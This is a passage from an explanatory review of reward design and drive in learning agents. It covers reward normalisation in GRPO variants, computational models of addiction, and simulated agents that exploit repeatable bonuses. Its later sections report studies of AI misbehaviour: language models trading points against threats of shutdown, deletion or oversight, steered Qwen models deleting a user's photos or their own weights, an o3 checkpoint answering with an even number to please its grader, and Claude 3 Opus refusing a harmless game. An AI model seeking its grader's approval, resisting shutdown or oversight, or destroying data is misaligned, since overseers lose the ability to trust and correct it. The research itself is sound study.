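| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

GDPO was moderately better than GRPO, though its lead was smaller in the model with 3 billion parameters (82.23 against 81.64 per cent for format). Most surprisingly, the model trained without the division scored 0 per cent for format, although it learned to call tools about as accurately as with GRPO.

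Reward weights also had less effect than expected. In a maths experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a second reward for keeping within 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard competition test by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly made the model exceed the limit more often. Liu and colleagues explain that a short answer is much easier to produce than a correct one, so the model maximises the length reward first whatever its weight. The cancellation that Wang describes might contribute under GRPO, but it can't fully explain the results, because GDPO applies the weight after normalising.

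Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on the hard test rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Changing the length reward's weight also had a steadier effect on length with this restriction.

Large rewards can also dominate the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, give an example with three rewards in which the third accounts for 91 per cent of the variance of the total, although only the other two are closely related. CorrGRPO still subtracts the mean from the total, but divides by the square root of the sum of the correlations between the rewards. Correlations have no units, so a reward doesn't affect the denominator more just because it is large.

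This changes how strongly each group affects training but leaves the balance of rewards within a group unchanged. The formula also restores the effect of reward size, so multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies the advantages by 100. With only one reward, the denominator is 1, so CorrGRPO is the same as GRPO without the division.

A 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1 per cent of programming problems when trained with CorrGRPO, compared with 15.8 per cent with GRPO and 16.2 per cent with GDPO. CorrGRPO also did better than GRPO on average in tool calling. But the 7-billion-parameter model's programs ran without errors less often with CorrGRPO than with GRPO (80.7 against 85.5 per cent), and adding CorrGRPO to GDPO slightly lowered average performance across four programming tests. The main comparisons do not include GRPO without division by the standard deviation, so part of the gain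 could come from removing that division rather than from using correlations.

### When to keep the division

Removing the division fixed the household agents' problem but left the tool-calling model with a format score of 0 per cent. One mechanism could explain both results. When all the answers in a group are equally correct, format may be the only difference between them, and the division magnifies that difference to full size. This helps if the engineer wants good format and it does not interfere with correctness. In ALFWorld, however, the easiest way to make the next observation predictable was to stop doing the chore. This explanation is a conjecture, and Liu and colleagues attribute the 0 per cent to unstable training.

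Dividing by the standard deviation is most justified when reward differences within a group mostly reflect how well the model did the task. The division then keeps updates similar in size across tasks with different reward units and gives hard tasks more weight. Wang accepts this and cites a mathematical argument by Ge and colleagues that the division automatically adjusts the step size, with provable benefits for convergence. In the same preprint, Wang also cites contrary evidence from Bereket and Leskovec, who found that GRPO made models overconfident about outcomes that depend on chance, and that removing the division fixed this.

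An engineer can check which case applies by recording how often every attempt in a group fails and how much of the spread in each group comes from each reward. If most of the spread often comes from a minor bonus, and the model could increase that bonus by neglecting the task, the evidence favours dropping the division or dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Normalising each reward separately is not a safe substitute. Wang tried a version of this with the prediction bonus, limiting its contribution to λ. The models did not collapse, but they scored 27.9 and 32.1 per cent in two runs, while matching runs without the bonus scored 42.9 and 40.7 per cent. If a bonus makes sense only for successful attempts, as a bonus for short answers does, the engineer can give it only to those attempts. The division then cannot magnify the bonus in a group of failures, because it is zero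 for every attempt.

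## Simulated agents that pursue a reward too much or stop too soon

An agent that keeps returning to one small reward and ignores a larger one looks addicted. It may be overestimating the small reward, or the small reward may add up to more than the large one because the agent can collect it repeatedly. Researchers have built simple agents of both kinds. In another experiment, agents had a button that satisfied all their needs, and most never learned their task.

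### A drug signal that learning cannot cancel

The neuroscientist David Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, based a model of addiction on temporal-difference learning, which normally stops once the estimate matches the reward. But cocaine raises dopamine directly, however well an animal predicts it. If dopamine carries the prediction error, every dose produces a positive error, even when the drug is no better than expected. Leaving aside how Redish handles delays of different lengths, the error is

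δ = max{γ[R + V(s′)] − V(s) + D, D}

where R is the drug's ordinary reward and D is its direct effect on dopamine. The error can never fall below D.

Redish's simulations used an R of 1 and a D of 0.025. If there is no discounting, nothing of value follows the drug and the learning rate is 0.5, the first dose produces an error of 1.025 and raises the estimate from 0 to 0.513. After six doses the estimate is 1.009, slightly above the ordinary reward. On the seventh dose, the first expression in the formula gives 1 − 1.009 + 0.025 = 0.016. This is less than D, so the error is 0.025, and the seventh dose and every later one raise the estimate by half of that, 0.0125.

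| Times received | Estimate for food worth 1 | Estimate for the drug | Drug estimate if the error had no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| 6 | 0.984 | 1.009 | 1.009 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 2.184 | 1.025 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 13.434 | 1.025 |

Without the minimum, D would only have the same effect as making the reward 2.5 per cent larger. The minimum prevents any downward correction, so the estimate grows without limit.

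Redish's agent chooses between options in proportion to their estimated values. If the alternative is food worth 3, it takes the drug about 25 per cent of the time after six doses, 71 per cent after 500 and 82 per cent after 1,000, even though the food is about three times as rewarding throughout. A better alternative still reduces drug use, but by less as the agent takes more doses, so Redish predicted that giving people vouchers for abstaining would work best early in an addiction. In his simulations, raising the cost reduced drug use only about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards. Unlike incentive sensitisation, this model doesn't need the dopamine response to grow.

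### Objections and later models

Redish thought it highly unlikely that values really grow without limit. He suggested that each dose might weaken the effect of all rewards, for example by 1 per cent. In the example above, the drug's estimated value would then level off at a little over 2. Food would also lose much of its value, so the agent could still come to prefer the drug.

The model predicts that dopamine will rise at both the cue and the drug, even in experienced users. *Disordered gambling*, a review of behavioural addiction, reports that recordings from animals taking cocaine show this double response, but that results in people are less clear.

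The model also makes two predictions about learning. If one cue already predicts food, an animal learns little about a second cue presented alongside it, an effect called blocking. Cocaine should not cause blocking, because the error never reaches zero. For the same reason, an animal should never learn that a dose is smaller than it expected. Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) tested this last prediction in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*.

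Drugs may reduce how much animals learn from bad outcomes, rather than set a minimum error. *A neuronal mechanism underlying decision-making deficits during hyperdopaminergic states* fitted a learning model to animals' choices, with separate learning rates for wins and losses. Cocaine and amphetamine sharply reduced the learning rate for losses but left the rate for wins unchanged. This would also keep an estimate too high, but only temporarily, because slow corrections still add up.

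Another difficulty is that rats and people judge heroin and cocaine differently in different surroundings. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility ('liking') and decision utility ('wanting')* argues that models in which dopamine alone makes drugs rewarding can hardly explain this. Although the argument is about models of drug reward, not addiction, Redish's D would at least have to vary with the drug and the setting.

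Gambling poses a problem too, because it can be addictive even though no drug raises the gambler's dopamine. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* describes an agent whose large prediction error persists without any drug effect. The agent summarises where its actions lead, based on how it behaved when it always gave in to temptation. It never revises this summary and adjusts only a coefficient that multiplies it, so its estimates cannot match the true values.

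Other researchers kept the drug signal and changed the rest of the model. Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009) added a reward threshold that rises with long-term drug use, to represent a loss of sensitivity in the brain's reward system. Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008) broadened Redish's account in *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*, which treats addiction as a failure of decision-making that can have several causes.

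Redish's original agent has a single estimate for each state, so unlike hierarchical models, it cannot represent someone who calls a drug worthless but keeps taking it. *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Palod, Baths and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work by Keramati and Gutkin, in which upper levels represent abstract plans and lower levels represent detailed actions. Each level learns from the level above it, and a drug adds D to the error at every level. Leaving out discounting, if the top level valued a drug at 5 and D were 3, the two levels below would settle at 8 and 11. The estimates stop growing because the error has no minimum, but the lower levels still overvalue the drug.

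In Palod and colleagues' simulation, an agent chose between food worth 15 and a drug worth 15 that led to a punishment of 10. It chose the drug more often when a lower level was in control, and more often at every level when the discount factor fell from 1 to 0.8 and then 0.6. Discounting shrinks the rewards but not the D term in the error. Palod and colleagues have not compared their results with data from people with addictions. The model also requires the number of steps to each reward, which may not be biologically realistic.

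### A repeatable bonus

In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2027) produced similar behaviour with an ordinary learning rule, PPO. The agents trained in a small grid with a goal in one corner and a "drug" tile in the opposite corner. Standing on the tile gave a bonus at every step, however long the agent stayed. Prasad trained ten agents at each bonus size, each with a different random seed.

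The last column of the table gives the number of steps on the tile needed to match the goal's value at the experiment's discount factor of 0.99. The calculation sets the goal's value to 1 and leaves out travel time.

| Bonus per step | Average share of time on the tile | Steps needed to match the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | not applicable |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | never matches |
| 0.02 | 0.00 | 69 |
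| 0.05 | 0.50 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 11 |

Time on the tile jumps somewhere between bonuses of 0.02 and 0.05. Such a jump would be expected if an agent chooses between two whole plans, staying on the tile or going to the goal. It may not mark the exact point at which staying becomes better, because an agent may not discover that a long stay yields more reward. The average at 0.05 is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of ±0.27. Prasad says the analysis is restricted to agents that solve the task at least half the time, which is hard to reconcile with reporting agents that had abandoned the goal.

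Prasad repeated the experiment in a 3D environment, where agents saw only images and used a standard network. With bonuses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, agents spent 0.63, 0.78 and 0.74 of their time on the drug over five seeds, according to the main text, and 0.79, 0.78 and 0.74 over three seeds, according to the appendix. Both sets of results show strong pursuit at every bonus size, and neither shows a clear increase between 0.3 and 0.6. They differ on side effects, with the main text reporting that agents moved forward as often as before and the appendix showing a fall from 73 to 47 per cent of actions at the smallest bonus.

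Some agents in the same environment stopped too soon. A penalty of 0.01 for each forward step made little difference, but at 0.03 the agents almost stopped moving. Without discounting, penalties of 0.03 add up to more than the goal reward of 1 on any route of more than 33 forward steps, so staying still could be the best policy when the route is long.

The agents on the drug tile, like the agent looping through the checkpoint, were pursuing the reward they had been given, though not the designer's goal. In the 3D version, the goal is worth 1. An agent that took 50 steps to reach the drug and stayed there until the 250-step limit would have a discounted return of about 5.2, even at the smallest bonus. Redish's agent, however, gets less reward than it could, because it gives up food worth 3 for a drug whose estimated value is far above any reward it delivers. An observer could not tell these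 two cases apart from the agents' choices alone, but could do so by comparing each agent's value estimate with the return it went on to receive.

Prasad trained the most affected grid agents further, with and without the bonus, using five seeds for each condition. Time on the drug tile averaged 0.68 with the bonus and fell to zero without it. Agents that had learned to avoid a threat recovered much less often. After Prasad removed the penalty that had taught them to avoid it, they chose the risky route only 20 per cent of the time. An agent on the drug tile can learn immediately that the bonus has gone, but an agent that stays away from a threat never experiences the missing penalty and so can't learn from it.

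### A button that satisfies every need

Limiting how much an agent can earn from a bonus might prevent it from pursuing the bonus endlessly. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this in DoorKey, a grid task where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The reward for success is at most 1 and decreases slightly the longer the agent takes.

The agent also has three needs, which it relieves by seeing new views, picking up an object and opening or closing a door. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. The extra reward, a form of homeostatic reward, is the amount by which the sum of the squared needs falls. That sum starts at 0.75, so the agent can earn at most 0.75 from its needs in one episode.

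Metoyer then gave some agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. The first use earns a reward of about 0.75, but later uses only recover the reward the agent loses as its needs grow again. The best plan is therefore to use the action once or twice and also solve the task. When each need grew by 1/160 per step, using the action once and taking the shortest route gave a return of at least 1.47 on all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, roughly twice the most an agent could earn without solving the task.

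PPO agents rarely learned this. The table shows how many of 20 training runs produced an agent that solved the task at least 90 per cent of the time. In half the settings, the algorithm normalised the advantages within each small batch of data.

| Growth of needs per step | Advantages normalised | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | yes | 20 | 1 |
| 1/160 | no | 20 | 0 |
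| 1/40 | yes | 11 | 1 |
| 1/40 | no | 20 | 0 |

In a second task, the agent solved all 20 runs without the button and none with it. Agents that Metoyer trained on the DoorKey reward alone, with normalisation, solved 11 of 20. The extra reward therefore helped when its growth rate was 1/160, but hurt performance once the agent could reset its needs.

Charging for the button restored the task. These runs used normalisation and the slower growth rate.

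| Cost per press | Runs solved (of 20) | Share of steps spent pressing | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

Metoyer had predicted that only about three runs would succeed at a cost of 0.1. In a simplified version of the task, the best policy is not to press at all once a press costs more than about 0.011. The trained agents' behaviour also changed somewhere between costs of 0.01 and 0.1, but Metoyer tested no values in that range.

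### Why the ceiling did not help

The ceiling ensured that neglecting the task would never be the best policy, but an agent could still fail to learn a better one. The failed agents did not press the button obsessively. At the slower growth rate, they pressed it less often than the one step in seven expected by chance, and their other choices also stayed close to random. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent of episodes.

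Metoyer suggests that random behaviour already met the agents' needs too well. An agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs low and probably earns it most of the 0.75. Further training then mainly adjusts when it presses. The agent is rewarded constantly for pressing but rarely for reaching the goal. Nearly all the agents reached the goal by chance at some point, but of the 77 that did so and still failed, only seven had begun to learn the route. Metoyer has not tested this explanation. Normalisation may make the problem worse by scaling the rare reward against the frequent ones, but it cannot be the only cause, because the button was just as harmful without normalisation.

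The reward formula suggests another reason. Picking up the key normally earns about 0.25 at the start of an episode, which helps guide the agent to the door. If the agent pressed the button 16 steps ago, its need to pick something up has grown to only 0.1, so the key earns about 0.01. Pressing the button therefore removes most of the guidance that the extra reward was supposed to give.

This would also help explain why a modest penalty worked. At 0.1 per press, 91 presses subtract 9.1 from the reward, far more than the agent can ever earn from its needs. At 0.01, they subtract only 0.91. The higher penalty makes random behaviour clearly worse than not pressing, and an agent that stops pressing gets the guidance back.

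When needs grew quickly, some agents without the button pursued one need too much, repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. With normalisation, none of 20 agents did this at a growth rate of 1/160, but nine did at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. In an earlier round at 1/20, these agents earned between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode from their needs, because the other two needs stayed high. Unlike the agent looping through the checkpoint, they had learned a policy that was bad even by their own reward. The behaviour did not last in the second task, and it disappeared in DoorKey without normalisation.

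These experiments used only two small tasks and one learning algorithm. Metoyer varied few of the algorithm's settings and did not vary the entropy bonus, the setting most likely to matter for agents that stay close to random. Because of a programming error, the agents got no reward for opening doors in the first episode of each training environment. Metoyer recorded predictions in advance for most of the experiments, and nine of the 23 hypotheses failed.

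### What small simulations can establish

A small simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a behaviour. In Redish's model, a constant drug signal produces growing pursuit, and this one example is enough to refute the claim that the signal itself must grow. Metoyer's agents are likewise a counterexample to the claim that a low ceiling on a reward is always enough to keep a learner on task.

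A mechanism that can produce a behaviour in simulation may not be the one that produces it in a person or a large AI system. A minimum prediction error and an outdated summary of the environment can both keep the error positive, so finding a persistent error would not show which one is responsible. The names that researchers give to simulated behaviour don't identify the mechanism either. Redish (2021) remarks in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* that the definition of addiction remains elusive even for people, and Prasad calls the simulated disorders "computational analogies, not clinical equivalences".

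Larger systems may also lack the conditions that a mechanism needs. Metoyer's agents began by acting at random and rarely reached the goal, whereas a language model usually starts reinforcement learning with some ability to do its task. Metoyer speculates that a reward a language model could satisfy by itself might compete with a rare task reward under GRPO, but has not tested this. Wang's household agents, whose prediction bonus displaced their chores, are closer evidence. However, they lost a skill they had begun to learn, whereas most of Metoyer's agents never learned their task. To test whether the same mechanism operates in a large system, researchers would have to add and remove the self-satisfied reward there and record whether task learning fails and recovers.

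## Measuring drive in a trained agent

An experimenter can measure how strongly a trained agent pursues something by removing that thing, observing how reliably the agent goes after it, or testing what the agent will give up to get it. With a language model, the experimenter can also change what the model believes its grader rewards. Each of these measurements is also affected by things other than drive, such as how fast the agent learns or how it interprets a word.

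### Taking the reward away

In an extinction test, the experimenter stops the reward and counts how many more times the agent tries to get it. Suppose an agent has learned that pressing a lever is worth 10, and its learning rate is 0.1. Each unrewarded press lowers the estimate by a tenth, so after n presses it is

10 × 0.9ⁿ

The estimate is 1.09 after 21 presses and 0.98 after 22. If the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate and its alternative is worth 1, it stops pressing the lever after the 22nd press.

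| Stored value of the lever | Learning rate | Value of the alternative | Unrewarded presses before giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 22 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1 | 29 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 44 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1 | 21 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 0 (frozen policy) | 1 | never gives up |

Multiplying the stored value by ten only doubles the count, and doubling the learning rate cancels the increase. An experimenter who compared two agents by persistence alone could easily rank them in the wrong order.

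Comparing two rewards within one agent is more informative. At a learning rate of 0.1, each extra press corresponds to a stored value about 11 per cent larger. If the agent pressed a sugar lever 29 times and a salt lever 22 times, its stored value for sugar was roughly twice that for salt. This comparison works only if the experimenter knows the learning rate and the rate is the same for both levers. In a neural network, unlearning one lever may also lower the estimate for the other.

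An agent with a frozen policy keeps pressing a lever indefinitely after the reward stops, whether each press used to earn 10 or 1.1. Continuing training doesn't always make persistence depend on the size of the old reward. If an experimenter removed every reward from a language model's task under GRPO, the model would get no update except from the KL penalty, and it might keep attempting the task however small the old reward had been. A frozen language model can, however, stop trying if its context includes its earlier failures, and its persistence then depends on how it responds to evidence of failure.

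A devaluation test makes an outcome less valuable and checks whether the agent pursues it less, even before experiencing the outcome at its reduced value. For example, an experimenter could fill the delivery robot's battery and see whether the robot still heads for the charging point. The salt experiment did the reverse by making an unpleasant outcome desirable.

An agent can keep pursuing a devalued outcome without having a strong drive for it. Any agent that stores a single value for each action will do this until it learns otherwise, even if the stored value is only slightly higher than that of the alternative. The agent may also have failed to notice the change. Devaluation tests whether pursuit depends on the outcome's current value, but it is a poor measure of how strong the pursuit is. A useful control is a second outcome whose value does not change. If pursuit of both outcomes falls,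 the experimenter may simply have disrupted the agent.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It is how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

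The experimenter first writes the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. An agent can pursue a goal well or badly, so the method considers every level of success the agent could have. For each level, it takes the most random policy that achieves it. In a task with several steps, these policies are the maximum-entropy ones described earlier, and a single parameter β sets how strongly they favour higher utility. (This β is the inverse of the temperature, and has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) With n actions to choose from, the score is

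max over β of the average total of [log π_β(action) − log(1/n)]

where π_β(action) is the probability that the model policy gives to the action the agent actually took. The total runs over all the decisions in a run, and the average is over the agent's runs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

In the main example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. The mouse can tell which side and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Finding the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1, so the mouse averages 0.6. The algorithm works as follows:

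1. Start with some value of β, such as 0, and calculate the model policy. At 0 the model moves at random and averages a utility of 0.
2. Subtract the model's average utility from the agent's. Here the difference is 0.6.
3. Change β by a fraction of this difference. If the fraction is 1, β rises to 0.6 and then, on the next round, to 0.66.
4. Stop when the two averages match. This happens at a β of 0.69, where the model also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.
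5. Calculate the score. The average log probability is −0.50 for the model and −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19.

The search cannot get stuck at a second-best β, because the predictive accuracy has only one peak.

| How often the agent picks the better of two actions | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 73.1% | 0.11 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 99.99% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

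Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't affect the score. If the cheese had a utility of 10 and missing it −10, the algorithm would find a β one-tenth as large and produce the same model policy. MacDermott and colleagues designed the measure this way because the units of a utility function are arbitrary. If they had fixed β at 1, a mouse that always found the cheese would have scored 0.57 with utilities of 1 and −1, and 0.67 with utilities of 2 and −2, for the same behaviour.

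The score can still reflect the scale of the training rewards if that scale changes what the agent does. Multiplying both rewards by ten took the earlier softmax agent from 73.1 per cent to near certainty, and this raises its score from 0.11 to 0.69.

For a single choice between two actions, 0.69 is also the maximum, so the score cannot distinguish agents that always choose the same action. A delivery robot that always goes left scores 0.69 whether or not the right-hand depot is open, although it accepts a much larger penalty when that depot is closed.

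In the bottom row of the table, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because the cheese predicts both behaviours equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who objects to this could make the score negative when the agent does worse than chance.

The researchers tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a goal in one corner and a cliff along the top. The goal gives a reward of 10, the cliff gives −10 and every other square gives −1. Wind sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. The first experiment used ε-greedy agents with different values of ε. The researchers scored each agent with respect to the environment's actual reward, then used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour.

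| Fraction of random actions (ε) | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall as the agents become more random. The large difference between them at ε = 0.1 probably comes from the kind of mistakes these agents make. An ε-greedy agent is as likely to make a mistake next to the cliff as anywhere else, but the model policy gives a low probability to mistakes that lose a lot of reward. No single β fits both the agent's accuracy in safe places and its mistakes in dangerous ones. An agent that pursues a known goal nine times out of ten can therefore get a low score for that goal because the model policy doesn't fit the pattern of its errors.

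In the second experiment, every agent was optimal, but the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to two, three and four. The scores for the actual reward were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. Reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence of trying, because more policies reach it by accident. The search for the best utility function gave scores between 32 and 36 for every goal size, because the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those squares were rewarded. With one goal square, the search scored 34.3, below the 37.8 for the actual reward. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search gives only a lower bound.

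The score also depends heavily on which outcomes the experimenter considers. Any agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal very little. An agent can also score highly for a means to its goal. If the robot's actions affect deliveries only through which depot it reaches, its score for reaching a depot is at least as high as its score for delivering parcels. The score also covers only the situations where the experimenter observed the agent, so it may not distinguish a robot that pursues the right-hand depot from one with a habit of turning right.

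### Finding the price

An experimenter can attach a penalty to an outcome and increase it until the agent gives up the outcome. The penalty at which it gives up is informative even if the agent always makes the same choice when there is no penalty. In an experiment by the biologists Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel, hermit crabs given electric shocks left high-quality shells at 17.7 volts on average, but left poor ones at only 15 volts.

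In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to nine language models. In a text game, the model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The researchers told the model that the goal was to maximise points, but that choosing 3 would also cause a momentary feeling of pain. In another version, they told it that choosing 2 would bring a feeling of pleasure. They described the intensity either as a number from 1 to 10 or with one of eight phrases, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" (or "exhilarating" for pleasure). They ran each prompt 50 times. When the prompt included no pain or pleasure, all nine models chose 3 every time.

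To find the price, Keeling and colleagues fitted a curve to the choices:

P(choosing 3) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(b₀ + b₁x)])

Here x is the intensity, and the switching point is −b₀/b₁, where the probability is one half. For example, if b₀ is 8 and b₁ is −1.6, the model switches at an intensity of 5. It chooses 3 about 83 per cent of the time at an intensity of 4 and 17 per cent at 6. The coefficient b₁ determines how abruptly the model switches. Each extra point of pain intensity multiplied the odds of choosing 3 by 0.20 for GPT-4o and by 0.06 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

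| Model | Pain in numbers | Pain in words | Pleasure in numbers | Pleasure in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | switched | switched, but went back to 3 at "excruciating" | switched | switched |
| GPT-4o | switched | no switch | switched | switched, but divided at "exhilarating" |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | switched | switched | chose points | chose points |
| GPT-4o mini | mostly avoided pain | avoided pain | no switch | switched |
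| Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 | avoided pain | avoided pain | chose points | chose points |

A model that avoids pain at every intensity has no switching point on the scale, so the test gives only an upper limit on how much pain it would accept for an extra point. The switching points that can be measured all involve a difference of one point, because the choice is always between 2 and 3. Offering 10, 20 and 30 points instead would help to show whether a model was weighing points against pain. If it was, it should probably tolerate more pain when the difference in points is larger.

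The most serious objection is that nothing happens to the model when it chooses 3. It is responding to a sentence about pain, and a model trained on human writing can predict how a person would respond. Keeling and colleagues discuss this possibility, which some philosophers call role-play. They think the graded choices are evidence that some models represent how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people, but they leave open whether those representations motivate the model itself. They also say the results do not establish even a realistic possibility that the models feel anything.

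Safety training is another possible explanation. Claude 3 Opus often refused to play, in one case explaining that it would not encourage self-harm even hypothetically. It refused in about three-quarters of runs when the pain was "extremely intense" but in fewer than a tenth when it was "excruciating", so it may also have misjudged which phrase described worse pain. Command R+ seemed to treat "extremely mild" pleasure as better than "mild" pleasure, perhaps because of the word "extremely".

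Later work has strengthened the objection about wording. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reports a preliminary run of the same game with Google's gemma-2-9b-it, which almost always avoided pain. The model chose the pleasure option in 98 per cent of runs when the prompt gave the intensity as a number, but in 0.25 per cent when it described the intensity in words. A single strength of drive for pleasure cannot explain both figures.

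In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced pain with things that might affect a language model more directly, such as deletion, shutdown, reduced computing capacity and human oversight. They also offered free time as a reward. Each threat or reward had eleven levels, from 0 (none) to 10, and the researchers ran each prompt 50 times. The table gives some of the switching points. A switching point below 0 or above 10 means that the fitted curve does not cross one half within the scale.

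| Model | Deletion | Shutdown | Less computing capacity | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.89 | −5.56 | 2.27 | 7.34 |
| GPT-5 | 4.14 | 12.32 | 16.42 | no significant effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.05 | 0.49 | 6.58 | 8.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.50 | 2.99 | 1.42 | 3.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.50 | no effect | no effect | no effect |

The levels for different threats have no common unit, so a 4 for oversight can't be compared with a 4 for deletion, and the table doesn't rank what each model most wants to avoid. GPT-4o's fitted curve for shutdown gives only about a 10 per cent chance of choosing 3 even at level 0, where there is no threat of shutdown. The word "shutdown" alone may have been enough to make the model avoid 3.

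Across eight models and six kinds of threat or reward, 23 of the 48 combinations showed a statistically significant effect of intensity. Only five also showed a substantial and orderly change, and 26 showed no trade-off. Mikaelson and colleagues considered whether models avoided shutdown and deletion only to keep earning points. They added a sentence saying this was the final round, which should have removed that reason, but the results did not fit the explanation well.

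Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, object that many such tests have no matched control conditions and no penalty for acting. Their own study shows why controls matter. In 25 open-weight models, they found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes sentences about pain from control sentences, such as those about fear or sadness. They then altered Qwen 2.5 models, mainly by adding this pattern to their activity, and gave them buttons to press. The altered models chose to delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, while unaltered models did so in 0 to 5 per cent.

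The altered models also pressed buttons that offered them nothing in return, so their choices can't simply be read as a measure of how much harm they would accept to escape pain. When the 32-billion-parameter model had to choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, it chose the harmful one 94 per cent of the time. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the pattern mainly disrupts the models' avoidance of harm, and is less likely to make them seek relief.

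### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that pursues its grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the task when the grader rewards the task properly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The study is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

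Some models already reason openly about graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a model that a user had asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt showed that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But a model can act on such beliefs without writing them down, and a capable model may suspect a test if the prompt states the grader's preference. The researchers therefore fine-tune the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals, that present the grader's preference as fact. The documents never show a model acting on that preference, so the fine-tuned model has no such behaviour to copy.

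Teaching a model a single belief is not enough to show what drives its behaviour. Suppose the documents say that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and the model starts using them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In early trials, one model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership started using comprehensions after reading that EU law preferred them, because it inferred that the leadership supported EU law.

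To avoid this, Højmark and colleagues train two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops. The other learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate of comprehensions when users prefer them)

If the copies use comprehensions 70 and 40 per cent of the time respectively, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. Rates of 35 and 60 per cent would give a gap of −25 points, in the users' favour. A gap of zero could mean that the model gives the grader and users equal weight, that it ignores both, or that it doesn't recall the documents.

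A gap in percentage points is hard to compare across habits of different strength, because a rate near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move. The researchers therefore also calculate the gap in log-odds, log[P/(1 − P)]. A change from 50 to 60 per cent is 0.41 on this scale, while a change from 90 to 99 per cent is 2.40.

They applied the method to four checkpoints, versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The documents covered three matters of coding style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The grader's gap over each rival, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose from the early to the late checkpoints. Gaps between pairs of rivals changed comparatively little, so the models had not just become more responsive to authorities in general.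 The rise was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on some other tasks.

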